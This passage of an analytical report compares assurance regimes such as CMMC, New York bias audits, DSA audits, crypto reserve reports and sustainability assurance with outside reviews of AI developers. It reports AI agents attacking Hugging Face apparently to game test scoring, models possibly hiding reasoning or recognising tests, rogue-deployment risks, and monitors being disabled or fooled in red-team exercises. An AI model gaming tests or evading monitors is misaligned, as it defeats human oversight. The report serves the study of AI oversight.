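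On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments a general condition of winning contracts four months later. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) quotes the department's reason, "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, particularly small ones. In September the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts too. The 110 requirements and the self-assessments remain in force, so the department is again relying mainly on the companies' word, which its inspector general found inadequate in 2019.

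The capacity example left out the possibility that governments will drop a compulsory check if it is too slow or expensive. They can also keep the check but require it of fewer companies. Witnesses at the congressional hearing in November wanted the department to mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer companies would need the full assessment. The department's task force had already reached a similar view, and Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force has proposed short- and medium-term reforms.

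Trust in the certificate seems to have survived among people who deal with it. In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 78% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it, and 75% saw value in it beyond qualifying for contracts. Only 23% of the large contractors were relaxing the requirement for their own suppliers. The survey comes from Redspin, which sells assessments, and its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. Still, getting certified is a better signal of care when there is no general government requirement to do it.

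### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8 (24% divided by 30%). The law sets no minimum ratio.

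New York avoided a shortage of auditors by setting a low entry standard and requiring only a shallow check from the start. Auditors must be independent of the employer and of the tool's developer, but they need no licence or particular qualification, and the calculation takes little time once they have the data.

Demand turned out to be low too. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) looked for audits at 391 employers and found 18. The law applies only where a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so the other 373 did not necessarily break it. Job applicants can't tell an employer the law doesn't cover from one that ignored it. Enforcement did little to help them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's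 staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The law has given applicants little reason to trust these tools more. More auditors would not change that, because employers decide whether they need an auditor.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and most published their first audit reports in late November 2024. The EU required reasonable assurance in the first year, unlike the American climate rule, which would have started with limited assurance.

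Few organisations had ever audited content moderation or recommendation systems. Large accounting firms took on much of the work, but the consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in auditing AI, audited Wikipedia. With few clients to serve and a fixed legal deadline, the auditors did finish roughly on time.

The shortage of expertise probably made the audits shallower. An auditor can test fairly directly whether a platform tells users why it removed their posts. The act also requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, but auditors had no agreed measure of how much reduction was enough. They could check that a platform had carried out an assessment and followed its own procedure, which is the kind of auditing that Power criticised. Auditors would face the same difficulty with an AI developer's risk report.

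The Commission kept its own investigations open rather than relying on the audits alone, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included the misleading design of its blue checkmarks. A weak audit does less harm when a regulator also investigates than when readers have nothing else to rely on.

### Reserve reports in the crypto industry

Crypto exchanges hold coins for customers, and stablecoin issuers promise to redeem each coin for a dollar. Customers of both want to know whether the company still has the assets. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, several rivals hurried to publish "proof of reserves".

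Few accounting firms would fully audit a crypto exchange, so companies bought much more limited reports. On 7 December 2022, the firm Mazars reported on the reserves of Binance, the largest exchange. The report covered only bitcoin on a single day in November. Mazars carried out procedures agreed with Binance and gave no assurance conclusion. Customers withdrew billions of dollars from Binance within about a week. On 16 December, Mazars said it had stopped this work for crypto clients because it was concerned about how the public understood the reports. The American audit regulator warned investors in March 2023 that such reports were not audits.

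A one-day check is easy to prepare for. An exchange that owes customers $100 million and has $60 million can borrow $40 million, show the accountant the full amount and repay the loan the next morning. In a similar case, the New York Attorney General found in 2021 that Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, had publicised a verification of its cash on 1 November 2018 and begun moving hundreds of millions of dollars to a related exchange the next day.

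Here the checks became shallower first, and then the supply of auditors shrank further. Enough people could count coins, but accounting firms with a reputation to lose did not want their names on the result. Even with plenty of trained people, AI developers could run into the same problem if the first auditor to approve a dangerous model is ruined by it.

### Accountants and other providers

Sustainability reporting met its growing demand for assurance by admitting engineers and consultants, who now do most of the work for large American companies.

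Velte's review of 52 studies found no consistent pattern of accountants doing clearly better work, which suggests that using other providers has not badly damaged quality. Some of the studies link accounting firms with better reports or more corrections of earlier errors, and others find no difference. Accounting firms more often name the standard they followed and describe their procedures, while other providers more often include recommendations for the company. The largest accounting firms also seem to favour limited assurance, so a report from a well-known firm may be based on a lighter check.

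This is weak evidence that wider entry did no harm. Of the 52 studies, 33 made no serious attempt to deal with selection, and companies with cleaner records may choose accountants. Many of the studies also judge quality by the published statement, which favors accountants because they are practiced at writing such statements, or by share prices, which are an even less direct measure of whether the figures were right. A fair test would give accountants and non-accountants similar reports with known errors and count how many errors each group found.

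Investors do seem to treat the groups differently. *Foreign Versus Domestic Institutional Investors* (Alsahali, Malagueño and Marques) studied companies in 36 countries between 2010 and 2017. Companies with more foreign institutional shareholders were more likely to choose one of the four largest accounting firms. Companies with more domestic institutional shareholders were less likely to buy assurance, and those that did tended to choose other providers. The paper suggests that local investors know the company and the local engineers, while foreign investors need a name they recognise. If so, a small specialist AI auditor could do excellent work and still persuade only readers who already understand the field.

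Sustainability assurance was easier to start in one respect, because engineering firms that had measured emissions for years mainly had to learn how to write an assurance report. Accounting firms entering AI safety already know how to do that, but they would have to find people who can tell whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good. Pairing accountants with these experts on one engagement would make better use of the few experts available, because the accountants could handle the sampling, the records and the wording. There is little sustainability research on how well such pairings work. Only one of the studies that Velte reviewed looked at accountants and other specialists working together.

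## What outside reviews of AI developers have found

Few people can judge an AI developer's safety claims, and much of the published outside review comes from one non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments that its risks were low, assessed the risks from AI agents inside four companies, helped investigate a serious incident at OpenAI, and measured how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. These six cases can't establish how well outside review works in general, especially since METR took part in all of them. But METR described most of them in enough detail to show what it had access to and who controlled publication.

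METR takes no payment from developers. However, according to Scripps News, developers have given it access to their models and tokens (the units in which they meter use of a model), which METR uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore withdraw this access as well as the chance to do the next review.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

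In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk. Its reasons were that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

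METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a critique by an internal team and samples of its test data. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person before it published its review.

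METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It had nine minor disagreements, which were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, and three significant ones, which created real uncertainty about part of the argument. It had no critical disagreements, which would have been likely to affect the conclusion. In one of the significant disagreements, METR argued that good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed, because the model might recognise when it was being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

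The review also made the disclosure more accurate. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but this works less well if training has pushed the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, and the published version listed 12, some of which were new.

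Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information, but made no changes. METR checked what Anthropic had removed from its own public report. It found the cuts small and reasonable, and confirmed that each was marked in the public version. Readers could therefore trust that there were no unmarked cuts, even though they could not see the removed material. However, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions.

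Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected they had missed more. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after release, which is too late to protect a model's first users.

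The May review was the most critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI might speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

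METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Suppose the cement maker from earlier makes mistakes adding up its fuel invoices, but an auditor who measures the emissions independently gets the same total. Readers would have little reason to trust next year's figure, even though this year's is right.

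In both March and May, METR published two versions of its review. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the updated version covers the changes Anthropic was expected to make afterwards. METR recommends reading the original. Readers of both versions can see what METR objected to and what Anthropic did about it, which a standard assurance statement does not show.

METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), notes that the section depended substantially on unpublished evidence and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The 2025 review had covered that question.

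### An assessment of four companies

Later in May, METR published a different kind of review, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. It expected that to change substantially within months.

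METR assessed the risk itself rather than a statement the companies had made, so no company could protect itself by making a narrow claim. But readers did not learn whether each company's published statements were accurate.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, although they could remove unpublished information about themselves. They could also withdraw before approving any of that information, and METR would not reveal that they had taken part. If six companies joined a review like this and the two with the worst results withdrew, a report on the other four could be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is. There is no sign that this happened, but METR knew throughout that any company could withdraw.

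METR says its dependence on good relationships with developers affected its work. It pushed back only on redactions that mattered a lot, dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Evaluators had described the same pressure to Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, but METR's account is stronger evidence because it comes directly from an evaluator.

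The better publication terms also did not become the norm. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve what METR published.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI let three outside safety researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

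Mother Jones reports that the researchers at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, or at most 18 working days between the three of them. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms come from the researchers' own accounts.

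The inquiry was an investigation of what had happened rather than assurance, which tests whether a published claim is true. That made the task easier in one respect, because the agents' messages and actions were on record. An auditor who uses AI to search such records can check the AI's accuracy by reading a sample by hand, but needs enough time on site to do so.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

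METR based its November report on its deepest access so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research explained about 80% of the acceleration.

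METR seems to have applied its standards consistently. In May it criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In October, employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, even though they would have made its finding more dramatic.

METR also contradicted one of Anthropic's published statements. Scripps News reports that METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, but it's hard to say whether that would have tempted it to understate or overstate its progress, because rapid progress can attract investors as well as worry regulators.

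Readers can't check much of this themselves because, although METR could publish its overall conclusions, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, METR included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

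Readers of an ordinary assurance report don't see the auditor's evidence either, but they know which standard the auditor followed and can expect another qualified auditor to reach a similar conclusion from the same records. METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret what they saw, so a second team might well have reached a different estimate.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues help in comparing these reviews. Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it.

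| Level | Length | Access and methods | What it can establish | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Use of the model through an outside connection, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in paperwork | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Logs, computing records, safety arguments, interviews across the company, reruns of some of its tests | Carelessness, selective reporting, differences between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
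| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Whether the company is actively deceiving its auditors | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on heavy investment in the necessary technology. The labels may mislead readers who know the accounting terms, because Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance" but concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three groups carry out reviews that the scale would grade.

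Any placement of METR's work on this scale is approximate. The three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closest to AAL-1. METR read unredacted safety arguments, as an AAL-2 audit would, but it relied heavily on what Anthropic told it, so a company determined to mislead METR might have succeeded. The four-company assessment was also close to AAL-1, although it looked at companies rather than single models. The Hugging Face inquiry used the kind of internal records an AAL-2 audit would use but took less time than a typical AAL-1 audit. The November report came close to AAL-2 on the question of pace, but METR did not examine Anthropic's safety practices as a whole.

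These reviews have most of the parts of a standard assurance engagement. In the reviews of risk reports, Anthropic made a statement, METR gathered evidence about it, and outsiders received a written conclusion. METR's "critical" issues also work much like material errors in an audit. The main missing part is a criterion for how low a risk must be before a company may call it "very low". METR judged whether Anthropic's reasoning was rigorous and its evidence adequate, but neither test sets that threshold. Two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still reach different conclusions because they used different thresholds.

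The November report came closer to having a criterion. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have crossed it already. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. Outsiders can follow a disagreement over a threshold in a published policy much more easily than one over the words "very low".

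### The September pledges and the White House accord

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's, rather than visiting briefly or relying on documents the developer provides. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting such evaluators in. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day, including "employee-like access".

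On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls". These assessments resemble the auditor's opinion on internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the law requires that opinion and auditors have a detailed standard to follow.

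The pledge and the accord therefore call for different things. A company could have an auditor confirm that its safety controls work as described without letting any outsider look around as freely as an employee can.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

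These terms resulted from bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose limits on access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

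Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If readers hear nothing more about that review, they won't know whether SecureBio found a problem or is late.

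Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, so they cannot own its shares or receive funding from it. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs rejected the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people working full time would put in about 10,000 hours a year, more than the 8,000 hours one company's auditor spent testing its financial controls in 2024. But METR's team also has to work out what to test, which those accountants already knew.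 Krell's objection is therefore stronger against a review of everything Anthropic does than against a check of a few well-chosen claims.

On paper, the arrangement could reach AAL-2 and meets some of the requirements for AAL-3. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR can't examine everything, and reaching that level would also require the arrangement to last for years.

### OpenAI's four agreements

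On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms, and Mother Jones describes further limits.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six people, with access close to that of the risk assessment teams | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
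| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and records, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitors | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
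| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers approved in advance | Findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The main readers of Goodfire's work are inside OpenAI, so it is not assurance, though it may still make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

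Apollo's assignment is the closest of the four to a standard assurance engagement. It will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo proposed in October that every developer's safety argument should include four such claims, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). A company has more difficulty leaving out unfavorable claims when the auditor chooses which ones to check. OpenAI has said that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim a test was meant to examine.

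But someone still has to define what counts as a pass. The claim that models have not attempted subversion is about the past, like the claim about monitoring coverage. An auditor could search the records for attempts if the criteria defined an attempt and specified how many records to search. The claim that training did not encourage subversion is harder to check, because training can encourage behaviour that nobody intended and that hasn't yet appeared.

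OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not only because a finding is unflattering. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI, or independent evidence, before it can publish anything based on a conversation with an employee. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to make a statement and that this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule keeps false rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

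Apollo's team has enough time and records for an AAL-2 audit, but its review falls short of that level because OpenAI controls the interviews. METR's work at OpenAI is also close to AAL-2, but covers only a single training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce's terms are closer to AAL-1.

### Whether this is employee-like access

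Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

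OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

The assessors will see far more than outsiders usually do, and they may not need to read everyone's messages to check a specific claim. But "employee-like" is a poor description of this access, because an employee can normally talk to a colleague without the company's permission. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they don't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The agreements look much better when measured against the accord, which is more loosely worded.

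### The dismissed researchers

The dispute over access to staff was especially tense because OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face inquiry. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied having shared its intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

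OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It did not say what the breach was, and the public accounts don't settle who is right.

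The dismissals could weaken outside reviews whichever account is true. If OpenAI punished researchers for being open with METR, others will be afraid to talk. If the researchers broke the rules, others may still not know exactly what they are allowed to share, and the safest course is to tell an assessor as little as possible. Clear written rules would help in both cases. Anthropic has encouraged employees to share information as they would with colleagues, which is a start, but they will probably judge this policy by what happens to the first person who tells METR something embarrassing.

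### What changed in the disclosures

The October 2025 review is the clearest example of a review improving a disclosure, because Anthropic corrected its account of the training pressure after METR asked about it. Anthropic also added some information about the computing power behind its models at METR's suggestion. In March and May 2026, METR expected the public reports to adopt the changes described in its updated reviews, and promised to review the reports again if they differed in ways that affected its opinion.

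Some of these corrections might have happened anyway, because Anthropic's own stress-testing team was also criticising the 2025 report. But the account of training pressure changed because of a question METR asked, not because of that team's criticism. Researchers usually have weaker evidence than this for sustainability reports, because they can rarely see a draft from before the auditor's questions.

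METR went further in its November finding, telling readers that a risk report already in circulation was misleading about an important trend. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a new analysis, but did not say that Anthropic would correct the August report.

All three reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments agreed that the risk was low. METR may have been right, and it did not hide its objections, though a critic could see the agreement as leniency. The harder test will come when METR thinks a developer's risk is high and the developer disagrees. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes plans for METR to review two of the company's incidents from the summer, which could provide an earlier test because something has already gone wrong.

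### Whether anyone measured trust

Developers hope that outside reviews will make people trust them more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists this among the company's reasons for inviting outsiders to test its models. But none of the reviews described here came with a test of whether readers afterwards believed the developer's claims more or understood how much METR had checked.

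The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives developers credit for being reviewed. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a variety of external testers. The grades reflect what experts think a careful company should do, so they don't depend on whether the public has heard of the testers.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that expert readers change their minds. Mowshowitz writes that the November report persuaded many people that AI would advance sooner than they had thought, although he had largely expected its findings. Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, well below METR's estimate of about two. If such readers did revise their forecasts, they were trusting METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic had mostly removed, and trusting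 Anthropic's August risk report less. Their lower trust in the August report was warranted if METR is right that it understated the acceleration.

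## Whether to start with the few AI auditors available or wait

Readers who changed their forecasts because of METR's November report were relying on an organisation that, according to CNBC, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some of those only test models or write benchmarks, so fewer could check a complete risk report.

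The White House accord alone commits six companies to finding an outside auditor or evaluator. They can start with the few auditors available now, or wait for more auditors and a set of agreed criteria.

### Money is growing faster than expertise

The widely reported figure for METR's funding, around $71 million in commitments over six months, comes from METR's own note of 14 August in its *Updates*. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR's tax filing shows for all of 2024. The comparison may exaggerate the growth, because donors can pay a commitment over several years. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year for all three, $71 million would last nearly five years.

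METR can't use this money to add auditors straight away. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes between March and June and giving some contractors full-time jobs. The new graduates add people to the field, but the contractors already worked for METR, so employing them full-time only adds hours.

Commercial firms are growing too. CNBC reports that the start-up Vals AI went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But Vals AI measures how well models do tasks in particular industries, which is different from judging a risk report.

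Accenture, a large consulting firm, could supply far more people than METR. Anthropic named it in September as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says the partnership offers AI products to banks, health companies and governments. A harsh finding could therefore put that business at risk, as well as Accenture's evaluation fee.

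METR's money comes from foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers but accepts free use of models, which can be worth a lot. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024.

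Donors who fear AI and prefer alarming findings could also bias the auditors they fund. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't suggest such a bias, since METR agreed in each that the risk was low.

Auditors are also short of time with the models. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four. SecureBio had to narrow its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Earlier access would have let the same people do more, so developers could relieve part of the shortage without anyone training new auditors.

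### The case for starting now

People who want to start now argue that auditors learn by auditing. In the earlier example, ten developers wanted 30 reviews a year and five qualified teams could do 15. Suppose each team also trains a new one in the first year, which slows it by a third. The five teams finish 10 reviews that year, and the ten teams can do all 30 in the second. That makes 40 reviews in two years, compared with 30 without the training. If everyone waits two years for better criteria, no reviews will be done in that time and there will probably still be about five teams.

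METR's record fits this argument. METR says the breadth of its four-company assessment let it state the limits of the risk without caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also reused a method at a second company. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and had disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR added that the systems would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also monitored the researcher's notes. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where they also found new weaknesses.

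These two exercises are good evidence that a tiny team can find real faults before anyone has agreed on criteria, but neither team had to tell the public that a company had passed.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) gives a more general reason not to wait, which is that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He suggests that developers try imperfect safety practices and keep revising them, as they do with products. He thinks critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

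Karnofsky was writing about how developers manage risk. The argument is weaker for assurance because a developer can replace a bad rule the next month, while correcting a bad audit doesn't undo a hospital's decision to buy a model because of it.

### The case for waiting

Karnofsky also acknowledges that early pressure to follow even voluntary standards could be misguided and obstruct progress. For assurance, the main danger is that an auditor without good tests or agreed criteria will give a clean conclusion and readers will take it seriously.

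Tests of AI systems are still poor. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The Frontier Model Forum says that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. If two developers each publish a clean review, readers can't tell whether one developer had an easier test.

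Auditors won't necessarily improve with practice. They improve only if they find out what they missed, and an auditor who wrongly clears a risk report may never learn of the mistake.

The Forum, whose members are the companies that would be reviewed, prefers to match the depth of a review to the danger. It suggests that when a model is far from a dangerous threshold, confirming the developer's own work may be enough. When a model is near or past one, outsiders might also apply their own methods. This would save scarce experts for the cases that matter most. But the developer decides how close its model is to the threshold, so a developer that underestimates this would also order the lighter review.

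Both sides are partly right because they are mostly talking about different things. The case for starting now is strongest for auditing itself, and the case for waiting is strongest when auditors would have to certify that a developer is safe. Auditors could now examine logs, test monitors and publish their findings without giving that certification. Readers would still learn about faults, and the auditors would gain practice.

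### Starting with the developer's own promises

An auditor needs criteria even for a modest review, and a safety framework already contains some. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from this point. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the developer does what it promised in its framework. Adequacy, the paper's term for whether those promises are good enough, is a separate question, since a developer could comply perfectly with a framework that is too weak.

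The paper offers three versions of such a review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
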